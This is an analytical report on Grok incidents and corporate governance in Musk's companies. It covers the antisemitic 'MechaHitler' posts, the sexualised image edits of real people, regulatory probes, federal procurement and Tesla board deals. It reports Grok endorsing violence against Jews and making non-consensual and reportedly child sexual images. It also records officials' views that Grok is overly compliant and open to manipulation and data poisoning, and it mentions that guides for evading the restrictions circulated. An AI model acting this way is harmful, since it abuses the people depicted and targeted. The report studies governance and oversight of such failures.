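| 12 July | xAI apologises and explains the failure. Tesla starts installing Grok |

During the 16 hours the update was live, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and endorsed violence against Jews. US lawmakers told Musk in a letter that it had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). Turkey banned the chatbot that week for insulting the country's president. Elsewhere, xAI was the only company that could quickly switch Grok off.

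xAI and Musk gave different explanations. xAI blamed the code update, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. But on the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative reproduced. The two accounts may both be partly right, since bad instructions can bring out tendencies that a model already has. But anyone deciding whether to put Grok in another product needed to know which was closer to the truth. If the fault was in code that only the X account used, removing the code would fix it. If it was in the model, every product built on the model might share it.

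Musk's post also suggests that he was working on Grok's instructions himself. The review that xAI promised in May was supposed to stop employees from changing the prompt on their own, but it isn't clear that any reviewer could have stopped the chief executive from doing so.

Publishing the prompts helped a little. Journalists could read the "politically incorrect" instruction and connect it to the posts, and xAI later removed it. However, the old instructions entered through separate code, so someone who checked only the published prompt would probably have missed them.

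### What Tesla launched, and what it checked

Tesla launched Grok in its vehicles on 12 July, at first only in the United States, in cars with a particular AMD processor. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Update 2025.26*, described Grok as a beta feature that did not issue commands to the vehicle. *Elon Musk's latest blending of business interests* (Mathews, 2025) reported that this version could not control the windows or air conditioning. Drivers could talk to it and choose its personality, from "Storyteller" to "Unhinged".

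All new Teslas delivered from that date came with Grok, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Grok AI Has Landed. Here's What We Know*. Tesla had sold almost 1.8 million cars in the previous year, so xAI stood to gain many users. On launch day, Tesla promoted the feature with a video in which Grok describes a date with one of the company's humanoid robots. TechRadar's *Tesla introduces Grok AI into some of its cars* said the description had "an awkward amount of detail".

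What Tesla tested before the launch is not publicly known. Tesla and xAI did not answer Mathews's questions, and neither had disclosed what one was paying the other. There is also no public sign that Tesla's board, one of its committees or a safety team approved the release, though one of them may have. Engineers must have worked on the feature for some time before July and may well have tested it.

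One can reasonably defend the Tesla launch. An offensive remark to one driver does less damage than a public post that thousands of people see, and this version of Grok couldn't affect how the car drove. Musk also ran both xAI and Tesla, so he probably knew more about what had gone wrong than an outside carmaker would have.

But Musk's own diagnosis makes the timing harder to defend. Two days before xAI published its explanation, he committed Tesla to a release date. On the day Tesla began installing Grok, he said publicly that the underlying model had a problem he had been unable to fix with instructions. A cautious buyer who heard this from a supplier's chief executive would at least want to know whether its own version had the same problem. Waiting two weeks to find out would have done Tesla very little harm, because the feature was free to drivers and had no publicly known deadline.

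### The sexualised images of winter 2025–26

The third episode, which was not caused by a faulty update, began late in 2025, when X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people on request, including by removing their clothes. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the targets, and notes that users often edited ordinary photos the targets had posted online.

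The research organisation AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images in the study showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these showed people presenting as women. The 53% would include legal images, such as those of consenting adults in swimwear. Citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Vergnolle (2026) says in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X.

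The timeline below draws on statements by Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, and on Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Start of the period that AI Forensics studied |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom asks X to explain how the images had spread |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 15 January | By this date, X has told Ofcom that it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
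| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation into X and xAI |
| 17 February | Ofcom announces an audit of X and Grok, using accounts that it controls |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case to illegal content and complaints |
| 3 December | The European Commission has still not reached a decision |

X introduced its restrictions about three weeks after the AI Forensics sample began and ten days after Ofcom got in touch. In July, xAI had disabled Grok's account on X within 16 hours. It could presumably have turned off photo editing just as fast, so the delay looks more like a choice, or a failure to notice, than a technical problem. One difference is that the July posts made xAI look ridiculous, while the image tool was a popular feature that mostly harmed people who had never used it. In the invented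 early-launch example, most of the harm also fell on people outside the companies.

The restrictions were also incomplete. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok would still generate sexualised images of a person even when the user said that person had not consented. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reports that in June 2026 WIRED reporters found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly.

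### What regulators have decided so far

Almost a year after the images appeared, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom says in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that it is still gathering evidence and plans another update before the end of the year. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

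Ofcom has already got X to fix one flaw, which let some accounts view pornography without proof that the user was an adult. X fixed it immediately, but the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's remedies for the violations behind a €120 million fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), but that case wasn't about Grok either. X seems willing to comply when a regulator asks for a specific fix, which is some evidence that outside pressure can work on a company whose founder has no internal check.

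However, Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate app and website. It explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, as they do on X, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person in a private conversation. This gap comes from how Parliament defined the services the Act covers, so it would exist even if a single company ran X and Grok.

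EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. X has produced three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok, whether as part of its service or as a related system. If X left Grok out because another company had developed it, the division between affiliates helped to keep a dangerous product out of an assessment meant to identify such dangers. X may instead have read the law narrowly, as independent platforms also do.

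At least 37 US attorneys general sent xAI a letter demanding that it protect women and children. Vergnolle also cites lawsuits accusing xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and leaving out standard safeguards. The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations.

### How the General Services Administration and the Pentagon responded

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for US federal agencies, seemed ready to buy Grok before the chatbot's antisemitic posts in July 2025. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported that GSA staff met xAI representatives on 4 June and that an xAI contract on a reseller's website was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". By mid-August OpenAI and Anthropic had deals with the agency, but xAI did not. Two sources told WIRED they believed the posts were the reason. GSA said only that the absence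 of a model was not a final decision.

Meanwhile, GSA's AI safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4. The team tried to reproduce the behaviour people had reported, looked for its cause and checked for systematic bias, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. It gave its results to the office of the agency's chief data officer, which concluded that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines. On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents each.

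GSA's deal came 79 days after xAI had switched Grok off, while the Tesla launch came four days after. The agency still kept Grok off USAi, its platform for trying out AI models, because its testing had not finished, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, a summary of another FedScoop report.

The Defense Department moved much faster. In July 2025, the same month as Grok's antisemitic posts, it gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026, weeks after the scandal over sexualised images, the department agreed to use Grok in classified systems. xAI had accepted its demand to use the company's models in all lawful scenarios, according to a Wall Street Journal article preserved in the AI Incident Database. Anthropic had insisted on keeping some restrictions. A supplier's willingness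 to drop restrictions may have counted for more than its safety record.

The Pentagon did this despite warnings from elsewhere in the government. GSA officials had described Grok as overly compliant and open to manipulation, according to *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, a statement by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that has campaigned against federal use of Grok. Officials also thought Grok was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by planting bad material in the data it learns from. Futurism reported that these concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA. In March 2026, Senator Warren's office wrote to the department to ask how it planned to manage the risks, and noted that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up on Google.

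The officials' complaint about Grok's compliance resembles what Musk wrote about the model on 9 July 2025. If the officials were right, xAI's code fix had not removed the weakness, and Tesla drivers may have been talking to a model that still had this weakness.

### What a comparison of three buyers can show

The Tesla and GSA cases fit the prediction that affiliates adopt a founder's models sooner and with fewer conditions than unconnected buyers. GSA delayed, ran its own tests and tried to find the cause of the failure. Tesla launched within days, and any testing it did is not public.

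Unlike X and Tesla, the Pentagon is independent of Musk and could have refused Grok, but that independence did not make it cautious. It signed a contract in the same month as Grok's antisemitic posts and put Grok into classified systems soon after the image scandal.

The federal agencies aren't perfect examples of unconnected buyers either. Musk had advised President Trump, and the two had clashed by the summer of 2025. The government also relies heavily on SpaceX. Politics might therefore have contributed to both GSA's delay and the Pentagon's haste. A talking feature in a car also needs less scrutiny than a model that civil servants might use to handle confidential records. Slow government purchasing is a weaker explanation for GSA's delay, because the agency had signed with xAI's competitors weeks earlier.

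The comparison is therefore too small to show that Tesla launched Grok quickly because it belongs to Musk's group. It does show that a buyer could reasonably wait and test Grok because of the July posts, and still make a deal. An unconnected carmaker that xAI had offered Grok in the same month would be a much better comparison.

Tesla has since expanded what Grok can do. It added hands-free activation in spring 2026, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches Spring Update 2026 software with 'Hey Grok' and more*, and new commands for the car in July, according to *Tesla 2026.26 Summer Update* (2026), a post by the accessory seller BASENOR. The image scandal isn't much of a reason to stop drivers from opening a window by voice, but it matters more who at Tesla can turn Grok off as Grok becomes able to do more in the car. Tesla doesn't appear to have said who that is.

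### xAI's safety staff and its promises

xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to The Washington Post. Vergnolle attributes the figure to internal documents. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The team's size may understate xAI's safety work, because engineers outside the team can build safeguards and X has its own content moderators. SpaceX may also have hired more people since. But a team of two or three would struggle to test each new model, let alone argue with the rest of the company about whether to release it.

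*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, announced his departure in February 2026. By then half of the founding team had left, and at least six other researchers had gone within a few weeks. Nolan's count relies on public posts by the people leaving, which establish that they left. The posts aren't evidence that xAI pushed them out for raising safety concerns, because people leave after mergers for many reasons, including money. In March Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

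xAI did publish a risk management framework in August 2025. Its critics' complaint is that it has not matched the detail that other developers provide, for example on how they would prevent their models from helping with cyberattacks.

To its credit, xAI published its system prompts when it had no obvious duty to, and it publicly explained the July failure within four days of disabling Grok. It also let the government test its models, and by May 2026 it had expanded an agreement that allows federal testing before release. Such tests could matter more than a bigger safety team, because Musk can't dismiss the testers. But GSA's staff could recommend against using Grok in government and had no power over what xAI released to everyone else.

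### The letter to SpaceX's investors and what the prospectus disclosed

In May 2026, as SpaceX prepared to go public, a group of nonprofits published a letter warning its future investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. Guidelight AI Standards co-wrote the letter. The new organisation was founded by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser. Encode AI, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also signed, WIRED reported.

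The authors cited the "white genocide" replies, the sexualised images and xAI's tiny safety team. They wanted SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, which had become uncertain after SpaceX agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If so, they wanted xAI to publish a safety and governance plan. Hedley told WIRED that xAI's safety practices were the worst among leading developers "nearly across the board".

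Adler and Hedley based their criticism on public incidents and press reports, not inside knowledge of xAI. Both once worked for one of its main competitors, although Hedley left in 2019 and Adler in 2024. They acknowledged the expanded government testing and wrote that xAI's record did not rule out "a better future for the company". SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED.

The letter addresses safety indirectly, through investors. They have reason to ask about harms that lead to fines or lawsuits, but much less reason to ask about harms that SpaceX will never pay for. Because Musk controls the votes, investors who dislike the answers can sell their shares but can't change the policy.

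In its prospectus, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. That is about one week of SpaceX's revenue. Fines of that size would hurt an independent xAI, but the merger made them easier to absorb.

In June, SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds and owns no SpaceX shares, complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX's prospectus omitted the departure of most of xAI's co-founders in February and March and Musk's remarks about rebuilding the company. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SpaceX did mention "changes in personnel" at its AI operations in general terms. SOC was mainly concerned that the departures might have reduced the value of what SpaceX had bought. But one of those co-founders was the head of safety, and an investor who read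 only the prospectus would not have learned that he had left.

### Whether haste and competition explain these events

Every AI developer is under pressure to release products quickly, whether or not a founder controls it. Adler, drawing on his time at OpenAI, told WIRED that commercial labs feel strong pressure to deal with safety issues fast, and that some problems can't be handled quickly. xAI had even more reason to hurry because it started in 2023, years after its main competitors. A company trying to catch up might well hire engineers before safety staff and launch a new model, as xAI did with Grok 4, in the same week that its existing chatbot praised Hitler.

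Haste explains the thin staffing better than it explains the incidents. Making a chatbot talk about South Africa does not help a company get ahead of OpenAI. The instruction to make "politically incorrect" claims and the "Unhinged" personality were decisions about what kind of product Grok should be, which a company could make whether or not it was in a hurry. Vergnolle thinks that xAI removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Of these motives, only speed affects every developer equally.

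Hedley argues that competition is not the whole explanation, because xAI has had a number of incidents "far out of proportion to its market share". If competition explained everything, the companies with the most users should have the most scandals. This is suggestive, but Grok's failures are also easier to see. Most chatbots give a bad answer to one person in private, while Grok posts on a social network, where journalists and politicians can find its answers. Some of the difference in the number of incidents may therefore be due to publicity.

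Much of the evidence also concerns founder control of one company rather than a group. Musk would have run xAI, and could have worked on Grok's instructions himself, even if he had owned nothing else. The group affected where Grok was released. X gave it an audience of millions and a ready supply of other people's photographs, and Tesla put it in new cars during what was then the worst week in Grok's history. An independent social network or carmaker might have accepted Grok too, but its managers could have refused Musk without risking their jobs.

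The best evidence for choosing between these explanations would be an account of whether anyone at X or Tesla objected to a release and what happened next, but none appears to be public. Haste could not explain one allegation, however. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy over the sexualised images to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 report in Le Monde that Vergnolle cites. They haven't proved it. If they did, it would show that a founder had let one company's AI model harm people because the attention made another part of his business worth more.

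## Tesla's board and three deals with Musk's other companies

Tesla's directors have had to judge several financial deals with Musk's other companies, whether or not they discussed Grok before Tesla put it in cars. Tesla bought the solar installer SolarCity in 2016, invested in xAI in January 2026 and negotiated a merger with SpaceX that autumn. These deals help show how far the directors use their freedom to refuse Musk.

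### How Tesla came to buy SolarCity

Musk's cousins Lyndon and Peter Rive founded and ran SolarCity. Musk chaired its board and was the largest shareholder of both SolarCity and Tesla, with about 22% of each. By early 2016 SolarCity was running short of cash. Musk proposed in February that Tesla buy it, but Tesla was struggling to build its Model X car, and its board postponed the idea then and again in March. The board agreed in May to look into it. Tesla made an offer in June, announced a deal worth about $2.6 billion in August and completed it in November.

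Musk owned nearly the same percentage of Tesla and SolarCity, so he had little to gain from Tesla paying a high price. His conflict of interest came from SolarCity's need for a rescue. A bankruptcy would have hurt his cousins and his reputation, and SpaceX had bought SolarCity's bonds. So Tesla may have been propping up SolarCity, even if it paid a fair price.

Most of the board had a conflict too. Musk's brother Kimbal owned SolarCity shares, Antonio Gracias sat on both boards, and Brad Buss had been SolarCity's chief financial officer until early that year. Ira Ehrenpreis and Steve Jurvetson each belonged to a venture capital firm with a partner on SolarCity's board. Of the seven directors, only Robyn Denholm was clearly free of such ties.

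Tesla never set up a special committee, so Denholm led the board's work instead. Tesla would have struggled to fill a committee without recruiting new directors, which may be a reason to recruit them before a conflict arises. Musk stayed out of some discussions and votes, but he talked about the deal with Tesla's bankers at Evercore and with SolarCity's managers.

Tesla's board bargained over the price of SolarCity. Tesla first offered between 0.122 and 0.131 of a Tesla share for each SolarCity share. Evercore then found that SolarCity's cash problems were worse than Tesla had realised, and the board cut the offer to 0.110. Tesla also asked its shareholders to approve the deal, and about 85% of the votes cast by those without a conflict of interest were in favour.

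### Why Musk won in court

Some of Tesla's shareholders sued anyway. The other directors settled in 2020 for $60 million, which their insurers paid, and Musk went to trial alone in Delaware, where Tesla was then incorporated.

Delaware courts normally presume that directors acted properly and leave business decisions to them. They are much stricter when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal. The controller then has to prove the "entire fairness" of the deal, which has two parts:

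- **Fair dealing** is about the process: who started the deal and when, how the two sides negotiated, and what the directors and shareholders knew when they approved it.
- **Fair price** is about whether the company paid or received a reasonable amount.

The judge weighs price and process together, so a good price can make up for a poor process. In April 2022 Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights applied this test to Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, assuming without deciding that Musk controlled Tesla. He found that Musk had been "more involved in the process than a conflicted fiduciary should be", and that Tesla could have avoided the problem with a committee of independent directors. But he found that the board had examined the deal seriously, that Musk hadn't stopped it from doing so, and that SolarCity was worth at least what Tesla had paid.

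The shareholders' expert valued SolarCity at nothing. The judge was more persuaded by the company's stock market price, the shareholder vote and the cash that its solar contracts later produced. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in June 2023.

The outcome was reasonable for a dispute about money, because the judge could check what SolarCity had been worth. If it had been worth less than Tesla paid, he could have ordered Musk to pay Tesla the difference. A model released after a poor review may turn out to be harmless, but if it causes serious harm, a court can't undo that by ordering a payment. A bad process therefore matters more in safety decisions than it did in the SolarCity deal.

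### How committees and votes change a court's review

A controller can avoid or soften the entire fairness test by letting independent directors or minority shareholders decide on the deal. Until 2025, approval by either a special committee of independent directors or a majority of the minority shareholders shifted the burden of proof to the shareholders who were suing. If the controller accepted both conditions from the start, the court applied the ordinary presumption in the directors' favour.

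Delaware's Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, made this much easier:

| Protection for outside shareholders | Court review before 2025 | Court review under SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Controller must prove entire fairness | Controller must show that the deal was fair |
| Special committee only | Shareholders must prove unfairness | Deal is protected, unless it takes the company private |
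| Majority-of-minority vote only | Shareholders must prove unfairness | Deal is protected, unless it takes the company private |
| Both | Ordinary presumption in the directors' favour | Deal is protected |

The committee must have the power to negotiate and reject the deal, and its members must act in good faith and without gross negligence. The shareholder vote needs only a majority of the votes cast by outside shareholders. SB 21 also gives listed companies' directors a strong presumption of independence if they pass the stock exchange's test, which makes the exchange's narrow definition more important.

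SB 21 also narrows who counts as a controlling shareholder. To qualify, someone with less than half the votes and no right to elect most of the board now needs at least a third of the votes, as well as power over the company's management. Musk's 22% of Tesla would fall short. Before the law changed, another Delaware judge found that he controlled Tesla, at least in setting his own pay, because of his influence as its "superstar" chief executive.

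The new law didn't govern the SpaceX talks, because Tesla and SpaceX had both moved to Texas in 2024. The protections for Tesla's directors therefore closely resemble those at SpaceX. Like SpaceX, Tesla requires shareholders to own 3% of the company before they can sue on its behalf. A 3% stake in Tesla was worth about $49 billion in December 2026, whereas the shareholder who challenged Musk's 2018 pay award in Delaware had owned nine shares.

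### The chips that went to X instead of Tesla

When Musk founded xAI, Tesla was already developing AI for cars and robots. In January 2024 he wrote that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. He had less than that partly because he had sold many of his Tesla shares to help pay for Twitter.

In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal emails at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. According to the emails, Musk had told Nvidia to redirect 12,000 of Tesla's incoming H100 chips to X. Tesla would get chips from X's later orders instead. CNBC valued the chips at more than $500 million and estimated that the change set Tesla back by months.

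Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. If so, the swap may have cost Tesla nothing and been a sensible use of scarce equipment. But an independent Tesla could have sold its place in the queue, or at least asked for something in return. There is no public sign that Tesla's directors approved the swap or knew about it in advance.

Tesla lost time rather than money in the swap, so an accountant checking the prices that Tesla and X paid Nvidia might have found nothing wrong. The swap also wasn't a purchase or merger, which someone would normally ask the board to approve. Similarly, a financial check might not reveal the harm from releasing a model early, and the decision to do so wouldn't normally prompt a request for board approval.

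### The lawsuit over xAI's founding

Nine days after CNBC's report, a pension fund and two other Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware. They accused Musk of starting a competitor to Tesla's AI business and staffing it with Tesla's engineers, and they accused the rest of the board of letting him. They want him to hand his stake in xAI to Tesla.

Musk had already addressed part of this, writing that one engineer who moved from Tesla to xAI had been about to join OpenAI, so Tesla would have lost him anyway. xAI's chatbots also had less in common with Tesla's products in 2023 than they do now that Grok is in Tesla's cars.

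The court doesn't appear to have ruled on whether Musk wronged Tesla by founding xAI. SB 21 doesn't apply to the suit, because the law exempts cases already under way in mid-February 2025. SpaceX's purchase of xAI has made the remedy harder to imagine, since Musk's stake in xAI is now part of his stake in SpaceX.

### Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on a shareholder's proposal that the company invest in xAI. The vote was advisory, and the board made no recommendation. Shareholders cast about 1.06 billion votes in favour and 916.3 million against, with more than 473 million abstentions, according to Occhino (2026), *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’*. The proposal won 54% of the votes cast for or against, but it failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which reduced its support to 43%.

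Musk could take part, so this wasn't a majority-of-minority vote. He owned roughly 410 million shares at the time. If he voted them all in favour, the other shareholders opposed the investment by about 916 million votes to 650 million.

Ten weeks later, on 16 January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. The November vote hadn't forbidden the investment, and the board didn't ask shareholders again. According to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, filed in spring 2026, company policy requires the audit committee to approve any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, executive or other related person has a material interest. The filing listed the committee's members as Denholm, Joe Gebbia, Jack Hartung and James Murdoch.

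| Step | Who decided | What Tesla's outside shareholders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Musk founds xAI, 2023 | Musk | Sue afterwards |
| Nvidia sends Tesla's chips to X | Musk, according to the emails that CNBC saw | Sue afterwards |
| Advisory vote, November 2025 | All voting shareholders, including Musk | Express a view |
| $2 billion investment, January 2026 | Tesla's audit committee, under company policy | Nothing beforehand |
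| Investment turns into SpaceX shares, February–March 2026 | xAI and SpaceX, under their merger agreement | Nothing beforehand |

Tesla probably paid a fair price for its stake in xAI. It said it invested on the same market terms as the other investors in xAI's funding round, who included large funds with no obvious reason to do Musk a favour. The investment had also gained value by the time SpaceX listed. The $2 billion is a small sum for Tesla, and its directors could reasonably believe that closer ties with an AI developer would benefit its robots and cars.

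Tesla signed the agreement to invest $2 billion four days after Ofcom opened its investigation into Grok's sexualised images. An investor of that size might have asked for better safeguards or safety test results, but if Tesla did, it hasn't said so publicly. The other investors, though unconnected to Musk, don't seem to have been much more careful, since they had committed their money by 6 January, when the images were already in the news.

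Tesla owns too little of SpaceX to have any real say over Grok, but its stake gives it a financial interest in Grok's success.

### How independent Tesla's directors are

Tesla's board classifies seven of its nine directors as independent under the stock exchange's rules, all but Musk and his brother. The seven include JB Straubel, a co-founder of Tesla and its former chief technology officer, whose recycling company bought about $12.9 million of scrap from Tesla in 2025. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* that they also include Ehrenpreis, who chairs Tesla's committees on pay and governance even though he also sits on SpaceX's board.

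Of the four audit committee members, Murdoch had taken family holidays with Musk, and Gebbia had worked in DOGE, the government cost-cutting project that Musk led in 2025. Hartung's son-in-law has worked at Tesla since 2016 and earned about $150,000 in 2025. This tie looks minor because the son-in-law took the job more than eight years before Hartung joined the board.

Two Delaware judges viewed Denholm very differently. Slights called her independence indisputable and relied on her account of the SolarCity deal. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick struck down Musk's 2018 pay award from Tesla, then worth about $56 billion. She found that the directors who negotiated it were too close to him, and called Denholm's approach to oversight lackadaisical. Most of Denholm's wealth had come from her pay as a Tesla director, which she had described as life-changing.

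Both judges may have been right. Denholm had been on the board for less than two years when the SolarCity talks began, and she made her fortune later. A director can be independent of the founder when she joins and become less so as her pay grows, because high pay for a part-time job gives her a strong reason to want to keep it. Without admitting wrongdoing, Tesla's directors agreed in 2023 to return about $735 million to settle a claim that they had overpaid themselves.

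In December 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court restored Musk's 2018 pay award, deciding that cancelling it had been too drastic, and awarded only nominal damages. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement in Response to Ruling* (2025) presents the decision as confirming that the directors had breached their duty. The firm represented the shareholder who sued, so it had an interest in stressing that part.

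By then Tesla had started using special committees. A committee of two, Denholm and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, spent seven months designing a new award for Musk of up to about 424 million shares. In a 2025 letter to shareholders, Tesla called the process rigorous and said the award offered Musk what he valued most, voting influence. At the November 2025 meeting, more than 75% of the votes cast were in favor of the award.

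The same letter asked shareholders whether they wanted to keep Musk as chief executive. His main source of power at Tesla is the threat to leave or to take his best AI projects elsewhere. He can't dismiss the directors, but they may honestly believe that Tesla would lose most of its value if he carried out that threat. A director with no ties to Musk would face the same threat.

Tesla's directors have unusually secure jobs. They serve three-year terms, and only about a third of them face election each year. Denholm won another term in December 2026 that lasts until 2029. Investors often dislike this arrangement because it makes bad directors hard to remove, and most of the votes cast at Tesla's 2025 meeting favoured annual elections. But the proposal needed a supermajority of all shares and got only 39.4%, according to Lambert. The same arrangement would also benefit a director who opposed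 Musk over a dangerous product.

### The merger talks with SpaceX

The largest test of Tesla's directors began in 2026. In July, according to DealStreetAsia's *Tesla weighs sale of China business*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla executives had been told to prepare to separate the company's Chinese business ahead of a possible merger with SpaceX. Musk called the report "fake news", according to CBT News' *Elon Musk denies reports Tesla to split off China business*. If the report was accurate, Tesla's managers were planning for the merger before there was any public sign of a committee to evaluate it.

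On 20 October Musk told investors that Tesla and SpaceX had both formed special committees. He said shareholders had asked for them and that he thought a merger would be a good idea (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*). He called himself a "conflicted party" who couldn't take part in the talks. This process was a clear improvement on the SolarCity deal, but by stating his preference on an earnings call, Musk still told the committees what he wanted.

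SpaceX asked its committee to evaluate a combination, while Tesla asked its committee to explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to the filings quoted in Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Tesla's committee could therefore have considered something short of a merger, such as a joint venture. Both committees went on to negotiate terms, and Musk said that a deal would need approval from both committees and the shareholders.

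The Financial Times identified the five members in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises the Financial Times article in *特斯拉与SpaceX合并新进展，五名谈判董事曝光* (2026), as does the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ in *FT* (2026).

| Member | Committee | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Robyn Denholm | Tesla | Director since 2014 and chair since 2018; helped to negotiate Musk's 2025 pay award |
| Kathleen Wilson-Thompson | Tesla | Director since 2018; helped to negotiate Musk's 2025 pay award |
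| Jack Hartung | Tesla | Director since 2025; former executive of Chipotle, where Kimbal Musk was once a director |
| Roelof Botha | SpaceX | Former head of the venture capital firm Sequoia and a PayPal executive before that |
| Randy Glein | SpaceX | Co-founder of the venture capital firm DFJ Growth |

The companies judged that none of the five had a disqualifying financial interest, but the Financial Times said they had close ties to Musk. The companies did leave out the most conflicted people, such as Ehrenpreis, Kimbal Musk and Gracias. Tesla counted seven directors as independent under the stock exchange's test but chose only three of them for the committee, which suggests that it took this conflict more seriously than the test requires.

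SpaceX's committee also hired Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs as advisers, and Tesla's hired Evercore, which had advised Tesla on the SolarCity deal.

A deal would also have needed the support of shareholders holding more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). With Musk's 20% in favour, it would have needed another 30% of all shares. If about 74% of shares voted, as on the 2025 election proposal, that would have been about 56% of the votes cast by other shareholders. At SpaceX, Musk had enough votes to approve an ordinary merger by himself.

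### Why the talks failed

On 3 December Denholm told Tesla's shareholders that the two sides were making progress but had no agreement. Four days later both companies announced that the talks were over. As quoted by Inquisitr, Tesla's filing gave valuation as one of the points in dispute, and SpaceX's referred to "price and other terms". Both committees then dissolved.

It isn't public which committee refused which offer. Musk's interest in the price is also hard to work out. He owns a larger percentage of SpaceX than of Tesla, so as a shareholder he would have gained from a low price for Tesla. But Lambert reports that some of Musk's pay at Tesla could have vested on the deal price alone, which gave him a reason to want a high price. Either committee could therefore have been resisting Musk or helping him.

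Musk had a clear interest in reaching some deal, because a merger would probably have ended Tesla's independence from him. On 4 December, SpaceX and Tesla had market values of $1.79 trillion and $1.62 trillion, according to TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026). If SpaceX had bought Tesla at those values and paid with one-vote shares, Musk would have had roughly three-quarters of the votes in the combined company, based on the share counts in SpaceX's prospectus. He could then have replaced the people overseeing Tesla's cars and robots as easily as he can replace SpaceX's directors now.

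The committees did not deliver what Musk had publicly said he wanted, even though CNBC reported that the companies had been rushing to finish before Christmas. This is the best evidence so far that directors in Musk's group can resist him. The SpaceX case is especially notable because he could have dismissed Botha and Glein in a day but chose not to, or saw no need to.

Other explanations are less flattering. Musk may have lost interest in the deal as the problems with Tesla's factory in China and SpaceX's work for the Pentagon became clearer. He may also expect to try again on better terms. And holding out doesn't prove that a committee made a good decision. Tesla's shares fell about 9% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that many investors thought a merger would have been better for them.

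The committees also had advantages that someone trying to stop a model release would lack. They were dealing with a single, very large transaction that couldn't go ahead without them. Their bankers could estimate what each company was worth, and everyone accepted that Musk should stay out of the discussions. Tesla's shareholders, who stood to lose from a bad price, could also vote, unlike most of the people a dangerous model might harm.

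### Whether a Grok release would reach a Tesla committee

The audit committee's power over related-party transactions is probably the closest thing Tesla has to a standing check on Musk's AI products. In 2025 Tesla had about $4.0 million of expenses under its commercial, consulting and support agreements with xAI. Tesla did not state in its filing how much of this, if any, was for Grok in cars.

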